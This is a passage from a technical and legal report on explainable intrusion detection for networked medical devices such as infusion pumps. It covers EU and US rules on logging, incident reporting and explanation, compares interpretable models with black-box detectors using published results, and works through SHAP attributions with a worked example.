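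A detector whose alerts make the pump stop the infusion is a safety component on any reading, because a false positive interrupts a patient's treatment. At one record a minute, a pump produces 1,440 records a day, so with the false-positive rate of 0.1% used earlier, it would stop without cause more than once a day. No manufacturer could release that design, but even at a hundredth of that rate, a hospital with 200 such pumps would see about three needless stops a day.

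A detector that only raises an alert is a harder case. If it misses an intruder who then changes the dose, the manufacturer could argue that the detector added no hazard, since a pump without one would have been just as exposed. But manufacturers have to list a device's risks and the measures that control them, and that comparison is weak once the pump's risk file counts the detector as a measure against tampering. The hospital then relies on the detector, and a silent failure leaves the pump in an unsafe state that its design was supposed to prevent. The risk file would also be good evidence that the detector's intended purpose is to mitigate a risk to health. A detector with that purpose is a safety component under the first half of the definition, whatever happens when it fails.

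A manufacturer could avoid the classification by making safety depend less on the detector. If a separate mechanism enforces dose limits and the detector only stores unusual traffic for engineers to study later, a failure of the detector may not endanger anyone.

A pump meets the second condition. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an active device that administers medicines belongs at least to class IIa, and devices in that class or above need a notified body. A detector in a simple class I device, which the manufacturer normally certifies alone, would fall outside the high-risk rules. However, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat certain self-certified products as meeting the condition too. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) advises that this could capture more AI systems than businesses had assumed.

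All of this rests on a draft from May 2026. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, although Jones Day predicts in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) that market surveillance authorities will treat them as a benchmark. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. Uuk (2026) mentioned no final version when he covered the Commission's work in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on 24 November.

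The draft also predates the July amendment. Its account of a safety function closely matches the new definition, so that part should remain. The wording on failure is less settled, because the draft's test is whether a failure "could" endanger people, while the amended Article 6 uses "would". A manufacturer with an alert-only detector might base an argument on that difference.

### When the high-risk rules start

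The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, so the pump manufacturer has until the later date.

In the same negotiations, the European Parliament and Council considered whether to remove whole product sectors from the Act's main regime. They moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where product law will take over most of the AI requirements. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the high-risk rules will apply to them directly. This may change, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B as well, as part of a separate revision of the device rules.

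Even for products in Section A, the Commission may limit AI Act duties where medical-device law or another product law already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt acts specifying these cases by 2 August 2027. The requirements it may limit include Articles 12, 13 and 14, on logging, transparency and human oversight, but not Article 26, which sets the hospital's duties as deployer. A manufacturer designing a pump today therefore cannot yet know exactly which requirements it will face in 2028.

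The high-risk rules also exempt systems already on the market on the start date, unless their design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model, provided the design stays the same. A pump launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the new requirements. Hospitals keep equipment for 15 or 20 years, so many wards will have such pumps well into the 2040s. Systems intended for public authorities, which might include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. It is unclear whether retraining a detector on new traffic counts as a significant change of design, so a manufacturer that retrains often should settle the point with its notified body.

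### What Articles 12, 13 and 14 demand

The July amendment left these three articles unchanged. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, in enough detail to identify situations that create a risk, support monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor its operation. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For the pump, a sensible entry would hold the flow record, the score, the threshold, the model version and any automatic response. Article 12 doesn't require the log to include the reasons for the score, but an investigator who has the flow record and the exact model version can compute an explanation later. They couldn't do this from a log that held only alerts.

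Article 13 comes closest to a duty to explain. The provider must make the system transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known circumstances that create risk, and ways to collect and interpret the logs. They must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

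People disagree about how far the phrase "where applicable" limits the provider's duty to explain. On a strong reading, a score that nobody can explain is not interpretable, so the provider has to supply reasons for individual alerts. On a weaker reading, the provider has to describe whatever explanation features exist. If there are none, it can meet the general duty by stating what a score of 0.95 means, how often such alerts are false, and which traffic the detector handles badly. The text fits the weaker reading better, because legislators who wanted a reason with every output probably would not have written "where applicable". A score with no documentation would fail on either reading.

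Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or stop it. For interpreting output, the article mentions taking into account the tools and methods available. This supports including an explanation method, particularly where the analyst has minutes to decide whether to disconnect a pump. But the article doesn't require a particular method, and a transparent model could meet the interpretation requirement without additional software.

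Authorities and notified bodies get more information than the hospital does. The technical documentation has to describe the system's general logic, its main design choices and the relevance of its different parameters. This is an explanation of the model as a whole, in the sense used earlier, for people who will never handle an alert. Small companies may provide the documentation in a simplified form.

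None of these provisions sets a test for whether an explanation is stable or true to the model, two of the seven items on the checklist. Technical standards might eventually provide one. Under the Act, systems that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching requirement. But only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. For now, a vendor that advertises its explanations as "AI Act compliant" has no official standard for explanations to cite.

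### Why Article 86 does not reach the alert

Supporters of explainable security tools often cite Article 86, "Right to explanation of individual decision-making". It gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

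The right in Article 86 covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those under point 2, critical infrastructure. A grid operator's safety system therefore wouldn't trigger it, even when high-risk. The pump's detector is high-risk through the product route and isn't listed in Annex III. The hospital-network detector normally isn't high-risk. So Article 86 applies to none of them.

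That exception does not apply to the detector that also evaluates nurses, because its use in employment falls under a different part of Annex III. A nurse who lost her job partly because of the detector's output could ask the hospital for an explanation. The hospital would have to tell her what role the system played and what the decision was based on, but would not have to explain the model's calculation in full.

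### What the GDPR gives a person

The GDPR binds controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. Flow records can be personal data when someone can link a network address to a nurse's workstation or a patient's bed. A hospital that runs a detector will therefore often be a controller, but that alone doesn't oblige it to explain alerts.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under most of the exceptions, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 lets people ask what data an organisation holds about them. For decisions covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

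The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims the explanation would expose trade secrets must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests.

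This is the most demanding standard in any of the laws discussed here. The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds right, and the requirement of intelligibility rules out a dump of the model's weights. It is hard to show that the standard applies to intrusion detection, because the alert about the pump evaluates a device rather than a person. A patient could argue that automatic isolation of the pump seriously affected her, but the argument looks weak because the detector would have assessed only the pump's traffic.

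Article 22 is more likely to apply when the detector acts on a user's account. Suppose it locks a nurse out, without human review, because she opened 300 patient records in an hour. A ten-minute lockout is unlikely to be significant enough, but an automatic suspension without pay would be. Adding a human reviewer does not always take the decision outside Article 22. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case, C-634/21, the court treated a credit score as a decision in itself where a lender drew strongly on it. The nurse's lawyer would probably cite that judgment if the hospital's managers approved every suspension the system suggested. National law can restrict access rights to protect criminal investigations, so the hospital may be able to delay its answer to her access request while it is still looking for an intruder.

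The GDPR also requires controllers to notify the data-protection authority of most personal-data breaches within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. The notice must describe the nature of the breach and its likely consequences, but it doesn't have to describe the detector.

### Reporting a cause under NIS2

NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, is the EU's general law on the security of important organisations. It covers healthcare providers and manufacturers of medical devices, generally those of medium size or larger. As a directive, it works through national laws, so details differ between countries.

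Article 23 requires these organisations to report significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. An alert alone doesn't qualify. If the hospital learns that an intruder has taken over its pumps, three deadlines follow:

- Within 24 hours of becoming aware, it sends an early warning that indicates whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
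- Within 72 hours, it sends an initial assessment of the severity and impact, with any available technical traces of the attack.
- Within a month of that notification, it sends a final report that includes the type of threat or root cause likely to have triggered the incident. If the incident is still going on, a progress report takes its place for the time being.

The root cause here is the stolen password, the unpatched flaw or the faulty update. A list of features that raised the score does not identify it. Finding it may require reading the firmware, as with the Contec patient monitor. A good explanation could still help with the first deadline, when a hospital has 24 hours to decide whether it suspects malice. The hospital benefits from knowing that the detector reacted to an unfamiliar address and not to a burst of retries, but NIS2 does not require such explanations.

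NIS2 also requires proportionate risk-management measures, including incident handling. The Commission has specified these measures for certain digital companies in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690. These companies include managed security service providers, which run detectors for hospitals and other clients. They must monitor and log activity on their own networks in a way that minimises false positives and false negatives.

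### The Cyber Resilience Act and its gap

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements and binds mainly their manufacturers. It excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, so it does not apply to the infusion pump and its built-in detector. The manufacturer must instead meet the requirements in medical-device law on information security and protection against unauthorised access.

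The Cyber Resilience Act covers the hospital-network detector. It lists intrusion detection and prevention systems as "important" products, in the stricter of two classes, so a third party must be involved in assessing them. This requirement does not make the detector high-risk under the AI Act, which counts only assessments under the laws listed in its Annex I, and the Cyber Resilience Act is not one of them.

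Most requirements apply from 11 December 2027. They include recording and monitoring relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to it, and giving the user a way to opt out. These records concern the detector's own security, such as who changed its threshold. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect their product's security. The final report on a severe incident must include the likely root cause, much as under NIS2. These requirements do not cover alerts that the detector raises about someone else's pump.

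In July, the European Parliament and Council added a rule to the AI Act under which high-risk AI systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The rule applies only to products within the Cyber Resilience Act's scope, which excludes medical devices, so the pump manufacturer cannot use it.

### United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act applies to companies that seek FDA authorisation for a "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The company must submit a plan for monitoring and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, provide updates and patches, and list the device's software components. The section does not specifically require intrusion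 detection or reasons for a model's output.

The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in premarket submissions, revised in June 2025 to cover section 524B, is more detailed. It recommends that devices detect and log security events, and that manufacturers describe where the logs are and how automated tools such as an IDS could use them. A manufacturer may satisfy the law without following these recommendations, though a reviewer will probably ask why it chose another way. Following them would help an analyst a good deal, because a pump's own log might show a failed update where the flow record shows only 400 packets a second. The recommendations cover evidence from the device, not how the detector works.

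The Security Rule of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, applies to hospitals and other healthcare providers that bill electronically, to health insurers, and to the contractors that handle patient data for them. Its audit-controls standard requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems that contain or use electronic health information. Other provisions require these organizations to review those records regularly, respond to suspected security incidents, and document the incidents and their outcomes. They must keep the documentation the rule requires for six years, but this requirement does not clearly extend to raw logs. After a breach of patient data, a hospital must briefly tell the people affected what happened.

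Either a machine-learning detector or a person reading access reports can help satisfy the audit standard. Either way, the hospital must examine activity, but nothing requires it to explain how its software ranked that activity.

In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much stricter Security Rule. It would require network segmentation, an inventory of technology, and real-time monitoring that alerts staff to signs of unauthorised activity. That comes close to making intrusion detection mandatory, but the proposal would not require anyone to explain a model's output. The existing standard applies unless a final rule takes effect, so anyone building for US hospitals should check the Federal Register for a final rule before settling on a design.

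The table compares the laws on the three duties. "Cause" means the cause of an incident, and "model's output" means the reason for a particular score or alert.

| Law | Whom it binds | Duty to log | Duty to report a cause | Duty to explain the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, detector as a safety component of a pump (from 2 August 2028) | Manufacturer, and the hospital as deployer | Yes | Mostly left to medical-device law | Partly: staff must be able to interpret the output |
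| AI Act, cybersecurity detector on a hospital network | Vendor and hospital | No | No | No, unless its use falls under Annex III, such as evaluating staff |
| GDPR | Controller, usually the hospital | No specific duty for detectors | Nature of a personal-data breach, within 72 hours | Yes, to a person subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects |
| NIS2 | Healthcare providers and device makers, generally of medium size or larger | Indirectly, through risk management | Yes, the likely root cause of a significant incident | No |
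| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of network detectors; medical devices are excluded | Yes, from 11 December 2027 | Yes, for severe incidents affecting the product, since 11 September 2026 | No |
| Section 524B and FDA guidance | Companies seeking authorisation for connected devices | Recommended in the guidance | No, but a plan for vulnerabilities is compulsory | No |
| HIPAA Security Rule and breach notices | Healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors | Yes, for systems with electronic health information | A brief account of what happened, after a breach | No |

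## Choosing a detector that can be read directly

The main models that people can read directly are logistic regression, decision trees, rule lists and additive models, and each produces a different kind of explanation.

### How each kind of model reaches a decision

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight. It multiplies every feature by its weight, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

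*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, and *f*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

Suppose the invented pump has a *z* of −2.94 in a normal minute, which gives its usual score of 0.05. In the suspicious minute, the larger share of connection requests adds 2.9, the packet rate adds 2.0 and the unfamiliar address adds 1.0, bringing *z* to 2.96 and the score to 0.95. The explanation is this list of contributions, which anyone can check by adding them up. The model's weakness is that each feature has a single weight, so going from 5 to 105 packets a second always adds as much to *z* as going from 300 to 400, whatever else the pump is doing. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) add in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* that the weights can be compared only if the features are on a common scale.

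A decision tree leads each record through yes-or-no questions to an endpoint, called a leaf. The leaf's score is usually the share of attacks among the training records that ended there. A small invented tree for the pump might have five leaves, with a dash where the tree skips a question:

| More than 100 packets a second? | More than half are connection requests? | Unfamiliar address? | Score |
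|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | No | 0.05 |
| No | – | Yes | 0.30 |
| Yes | No | – | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.60 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.95 |

The pump sent 400 packets a second, so the answer to the first question is yes. Connection requests made up 90% of them and the address was unfamiliar, so the record ends in the bottom row. If 190 of the 200 training records in that leaf were attacks, the score is 0.95. The reason for the alert is the three conditions joined with "and".

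The tree also shows what would have changed the result. A fast download of a drug library would score only 0.20, because few of its packets are connection requests. Logistic regression can't make one feature's effect depend on another unless the builder adds a combined feature. But the tree's reason contains thresholds, not the pump's normal behavior, so the console should add that the usual rate is 5. Thresholds are also abrupt, so a pump that sends 99 packets a second takes a different path from one that sends 101.

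A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first one that matches decides the outcome. One for the pump could begin "if the address is unfamiliar and more than half the packets are connection requests, alert". That rule alone would explain this alert. An alert from the tenth rule is harder to explain, because it also depends on the first nine not matching. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes RIPPER, which learns such lists, as one of the most widely used interpretable classifiers. RuleFit, a related method, adds up many weighted rules, which can make it less transparent than a rule list.

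An additive model keeps the sum from logistic regression but replaces each weight with a curve:

*z* = *β*₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

Here *β*₀ is a constant, each *fᵢ* is a curve for one feature, and the optional *fᵢⱼ* terms cover pairs of features. The explainable boosting machine, developed at Microsoft Research, learns the curves from many shallow trees. Its curve for packet rate might stay flat up to 50 packets a second, climb steeply to 200 and then level off. An analyst can explain this alert by reading the curve's value at 400 packets a second, and an auditor can look at the whole curve. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes, these local explanations are exact, because they are the terms the model adds up. Pair terms can improve accuracy, but each needs a two-dimensional chart, and a reader can't take in many of those.

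### Listing what a device may do

All these models need recorded traffic to learn from, but specification-based detection doesn't. The internet standards document *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (RFC 8520; Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) sets out a common format for the specifications of devices with a narrow purpose.

A device that supports Manufacturer Usage Descriptions (MUD) sends a web address when it joins the network. Software called a MUD manager fetches the manufacturer's file from that address and can then set matching access rules on the network's equipment. Lear and his co-authors give the example of a light bulb, which may need to reach one control service but has no reason to contact a printer. A printer's file could allow print jobs from anywhere, limit the management page to local access, and end with "Deny all other access".

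A file for the pump might allow its own server, the local time service and the local service that looks up network names. The manufacturer can't know the server's address in each hospital, so the file refers to a class of controllers, and the hospital's administrator fills in the address. When the pump contacts an unfamiliar address, the alert can read, "This pump tried to reach an address outside its permitted list." This is a faithful explanation because the detector computed nothing else, and it names both the behaviour and the expectation that the behaviour broke. The standard concentrates on access control, but a hospital that is afraid of blocking a pump could record violations and send alerts instead.

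A list of permitted connections catches malware that contacts an outside server, a pump that starts scanning other devices on the ward, and a stranger's attempt to reach a port that the file doesn't open. It can catch these even when the attack is new. It misses misuse of permitted connections. An intruder who has taken over the drug-library server can send a dangerous library to every pump along the approved route, and stolen data can leave through an approved cloud service. The list also doesn't limit how much a device sends, so 24,000 packets in a minute to the pump's own server would break no rule. If another machine forges the pump's address, the alert may name the wrong device. Lear and colleagues describe MUD as primarily a defence for the device, and say any protection against a hostile device depends partly on how the network authenticates it.

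The list can also be wrong. If a technician moves the server and forgets to update the controller class, every pump will violate its file at once, though the clinical engineer should recognise the address in the alert. A manufacturer's file can also contain the manufacturer's own mistakes. For example, a file based on Contec's operator manual might have permitted the patient monitor's suspicious connection. Under the standard, the files are suggestions that administrators can overrule.

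Older devices may not announce a web address, although a manufacturer could match their serial numbers to files. The method cannot cover ward workstations, because nobody can list in advance what a general-purpose computer will do. A hospital therefore needs another detector for workstations and for traffic on approved connections.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such decisions call for models that people can read. Her central point is that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box, so any explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user does not know when.

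A second model built to explain a detector can closely match its predictions and still give a false account of how it reached them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a second model could imitate its predictions by using race. The resulting explanation, that someone is likely to be arrested because they are black, would be false, because the original model does not use race.

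Rudin also argues that people often have to combine a score with facts outside the data. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for bail and parole, leaves out how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a clinical engineer judging an alert may know that a colleague moved a server. The engineer can see that the small tree has no question about maintenance and discount the alert, but can't tell from a bare score of 0.95 whether the model has already allowed for the move.

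Finally, Rudin denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Accuracy improved much more when she could interpret the results and use them to find and correct faults in the data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that any high-stakes decision needs a black box. Rudin accepts that some field might need one, but says she hasn't encountered such a field in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance.

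Neupane and colleagues took the common view that transparent models fall short in intrusion detection, and *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0* (2024), another survey, states that they "perform very poorly on high-dimensional data". Flow records are a weak example of such data, because they have a few dozen features, most with a plain meaning. In *Explainable AI for Comparative Analysis of Intrusion Detection Models*, Corea, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of classifier to 90% accuracy on a standard network dataset and found that most relied on fewer than three critical features, though 90% is low for a detector that has to deal with rare attacks.

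Rudin's logical point applies to a second model that imitates the first. It doesn't rule out narrower claims about the black box, which can be exactly true even though they leave out most of the model. For example, running the black box again would easily check whether "the score would have been below 0.5 if connection requests had made up 10% of the packets."

A readable model can still give unstable reasons. When Subasi and colleagues retrained decision trees with different random seeds, they got different trees. On one of their two datasets, the most important features also changed. Each reason was faithful to its own tree, but a hospital that retrains its model every month could get a new reason for the same traffic.

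One objection to readable rules, which courts and banks also face, is that people can use them to avoid detection. An intruder who learns that the threshold is 100 packets a second can send 99. This is a reason to keep the rules within the hospital, but its own staff should still be able to read them. An attacker who can probe a black box may also find its thresholds.

### The cost in accuracy

Rudin's case is strongest if the readable model performs about as well as its rivals, and recent IoT results show that whether it does depends on the measure used. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) compared four models on CICIoT2023, a public dataset recorded on a network of 105 IoT devices, after removing duplicate records. The last column applies each false-positive rate to the invented hospital's 1.44 million records a day.

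| Model | F1 score | Attack records caught | False-positive rate | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.898 | 82.9% | 30.8% | 444,000 |
| Decision tree | 0.9854 | 97.2% | 0.97% | 14,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.9856 | 97.2% | 0.46% | 6,600 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 0.984 | 96.9% | 0.23% | 3,300 |

The decision tree's F1 score is only 0.0002 lower than that of XGBoost, a gradient-boosting model, but the tree flags twice as many harmless records while catching the same share of attacks. The scores are close because about 95% of the test records were attacks, so errors on the few harmless ones barely affect F1. On a hospital network, most records are harmless, and an analyst would mainly notice the false alarms. The detectors would need a higher threshold to be usable there, but the tree's 7,400 extra false alerts a day are a better measure of its disadvantage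 than the difference in F1.

The F1 score can be badly misleading. Tolay lowered the threshold of a logistic regression model from 0.50 to 0.11, the value that gave the best F1 score on separate validation data. This raised the F1 score on the test records to 0.939, but it also raised the share of harmless records flagged from 31% to 69%.

Part of the tree's disadvantage may be fixable. After Tolay removed one influential feature and retrained the tree, its false-positive rate fell to 0.82%. This fits Rudin's experience that work on the data can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

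Two other comparisons found little or no loss. Subasi and colleagues found that trees did about as well as a neural network on traffic from a 5G test network and on a set of denial-of-service attacks. However, they had deliberately kept the neural network small, and they concluded that the existing datasets are too easy to justify complex models. Hoenig, Holland and Nanor (2025) found that decision trees for IoT came within 2% of the best neural networks and had by far the shortest training and testing times.

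The loss in accuracy can grow when a model has to identify the type of attack. *On-Device Interpretable Tsetlin Machine-Based Intrusion Detection for Secure IoMT* (Jaiswal, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) studies the Tsetlin machine, a rule-based model that learns clauses such as "high packet rate and not a familiar port". Each matching clause votes for or against a type of traffic. The group's related paper, *A Tsetlin Machine-driven Intrusion Detection System for Next-Generation IoMT Security* (2026), tests nine models on separating harmless traffic from five attack types on medical and health devices. The Tsetlin machine was right 90.7% of the time, XGBoost 86.2%, a decision tree 80.3% and logistic regression 62.0%. On the simpler task of separating harmless Bluetooth traffic from one kind of attack, all nine models scored between 99.4% and 99.8%.

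Jaiswal and colleagues then tested the models on another medical dataset, which has four attack phases. They measured macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes and so gives rare attacks the same weight as common traffic. The Tsetlin machine reached 97.8%, a random forest 95.1%, a decision tree 94.5% and logistic regression 61.2%. A readable model therefore scored highest in both multi-class tests. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers balanced the Tsetlin machine's training data with synthetic records, while for most of the other models they only gave rare classes extra weight.

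*Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (Pinto, Vitorino and colleagues, 2024) compared an explainable boosting machine with a random forest on traffic from ordinary computer networks. On one dataset, the explainable boosting machine reached 99.35% accuracy and the random forest 99.83%. Their macro F1 scores were further apart, at 93.2% and 98.4%, but much of that gap could come from very few records. One of the dataset's eight classes had only 19 records in total, and missing half of that class in the test would lower average recall (the share of each class that the model finds, averaged across classes) by about six points. Converting the same captured packets into flow records with different software made a larger difference than the choice of model, raising the macro F1 score by more than 10 points for the explainable boosting machine and by 14 for the random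 forest.

### When a transparent model stops being readable

Tolay allowed the decision tree up to 20 levels of questions, enough for more than a million leaves. Tolay also required each leaf to hold at least 20 of the five million training records, which lowers the maximum to 250,000 leaves, and the half-megabyte file suggests that the real number was in the thousands. An analyst can still follow one path of up to 20 conditions, some of which will probably overlap, since "more than 50 packets a second" adds nothing to "more than 100". But Rudin cites the finding that people can handle about five to nine items at once, so an auditor would need software to search the whole tree, for example to find every path on which a pump sending 5 packets a second could trigger an alert.

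A published drawing of a decision tree may leave out its lower levels. *An Optimized Decision Tree-Based Framework for Explainable IoT Anomaly Detection* (Ashikuzzaman, Akon and colleagues, 2026) trains a tree with up to ten levels on medical-device traffic but draws only the first four. The tree's average accuracy in cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data, was 98.93%, against 98.92% for a random forest. Its most influential feature was the sender's hardware address, so the tree may be recognising the machine that sent the attacks rather than the attacks themselves.

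They identified that feature with SHAP (a post-hoc attribution method) and a second technique. Wang, Azad and colleagues (2025) likewise applied SHAP and LIME, another post-hoc method, to trees and logistic regression in *Enhancing AI transparency in IoT intrusion detection using explainable AI techniques*. Subasi and colleagues treat a linear model's SHAP values and weights as equivalent, so SHAP adds little there. A summary of a deep tree may be more useful, but the builder then has to test the summary, which a transparent model was supposed to make unnecessary.

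Rule-based models become unreadable when they have too many rules. Jaiswal and colleagues divided features into as many as 40 intervals each, then set the Tsetlin machine that scored 97.8% to 2,000 clauses. The analyst mostly sees vote totals and a heat map of active clauses. The researchers' own examples count against their use of a higher vote as a sign of confidence. One harmless record received 20 votes for the correct class, while a misclassified attack received 32 for the wrong class and 7 for the right one. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested the explanations on users.

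The obvious remedy is a smaller model. A method called *GlassBoost* built a tree with at most four levels and eight features that reached 98.7% accuracy and caught 97.9% of attacks. The tree has at most 16 leaves, few enough to print on one page. *Intrusion Detection Framework for Internet of Things with Rule Induction* instead trains a small tree to describe a boosted detector, so the readable tree doesn't make the decision.

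A decision tree with too few levels can miss a whole type of attack. In *Deep Learning for Cyber Threat Detection and Mitigation in Healthcare-IoT* (2026), a two-level tree had 96.97% accuracy but a macro F1 score of only 74.35%. Its average recall was exactly 75%, as it would be if the tree recognised three of the four classes perfectly and missed the fourth entirely. Adding a third level raised accuracy on the test set to 100%. This suggests that the dataset hardly needs a neural network, although the paper cites the two-level result as support for one.

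A builder can therefore tune the tree's depth, starting with three or four levels. To see how many extra false alerts the small tree raises each day, the builder can train XGBoost on the same records as a benchmark and set both models' thresholds to catch the same share of attacks. If the analysts can't handle the extra alerts, the builder can add a level, try an additive model or improve the features before turning to a black box.

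## Attributing an alert to traffic features with SHAP and LIME

Developers who use a black-box detector, such as XGBoost or a neural network, usually explain its alerts with SHAP or LIME. Both methods give each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the detector's score. They do this by comparing the score for the real record with the scores for altered versions of it, and most of their problems come from how they alter the record.

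### Sharing out a score

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, takes its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. The attribution of feature *i*, written *φᵢ*, is

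*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*A*|! (*n* − |*A*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*A*) ]

- *n* is the number of features, and *A* is a set of features that leaves out *i*. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one, and |*A*| is the number of features in it.
- *v*(*A*) is the score when only the features in *A* are present.
- *v*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*A*) is how far the score moves when feature *i* joins them.
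- The fraction with the factorials is a weight. If the features arrived one at a time in random order, it would be the chance that exactly those in *A* arrived before *i*.

So a Shapley value is the average change that a feature makes on arrival, taken over all possible orders.

In the infusion pump example, R is the packet rate, D is the unfamiliar destination and S is the SYN share. Suppose the detector gives the following scores when the listed features have their values from the suspicious minute and the others stay normal.

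| None | R | D | S | R and D | R and S | D and S | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The packet rate can arrive in four situations.

| Already present | Score before R | Score after R | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1/3 |
| D | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1/6 |
| S | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1/6 |
| D and S | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1/3 |

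Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives 0.45. The same steps give 0.15 for the destination and 0.30 for the SYN share. The three values sum to 0.90, the difference between the normal score of 0.05 and the alert's score of 0.95.

The packet rate gets 0.45, although it adds only 0.30 on its own, because the Shapley formula also gives it half of the extra increase it produces with each of two other features. A high rate and a high SYN share raise the score by 0.30 and 0.20 separately but by 0.70 together, so the rate gets 0.10 of the extra 0.20. The rate and the destination together produce an extra 0.10, of which the rate gets 0.05. The rate's total is therefore 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45.

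The earlier hypothetical console display had the two main features the other way round, with 0.45 for SYN share and 0.30 for packet rate. Its attributions also add up to 0.90, so we need the scores for the partial combinations to tell which version matches the detector.

Lundberg and Lee justify the formula by proving that only Shapley values have three properties: the attributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets an attribution of zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more in every combination, that feature's attribution doesn't fall. But the proof takes *v* as given, so *v* has to be chosen separately.

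### What "absent" means

A detector can't run on a record with a blank in it, so the software has to replace any absent feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common ways to do this. The software can insert one fixed reference value, as in the table above. It can average the score over values from a set of background records, ignoring how the features relate to each other. Or it can average only over values that fit the features present, which is called the conditional definition.

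The choice of background data can reverse the ranking of features. Suppose half the background minutes are quiet and half are drug-library downloads, which also run at 400 packets a second but go to the usual server with few connection requests. The starting score rises to 0.20, because the detector gives these downloads a score of 0.35. The packet rate's attribution halves to 0.225, while the SYN share's rises to 0.35 and the destination's to 0.175.

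Both results are valid, because one compares the alert with a quiet minute and the other with the pump's ordinary mix of work. In Miller's terms, the background is the Q in "Why P rather than Q?", so a reader who isn't told the background can't tell which question the attribution answers.

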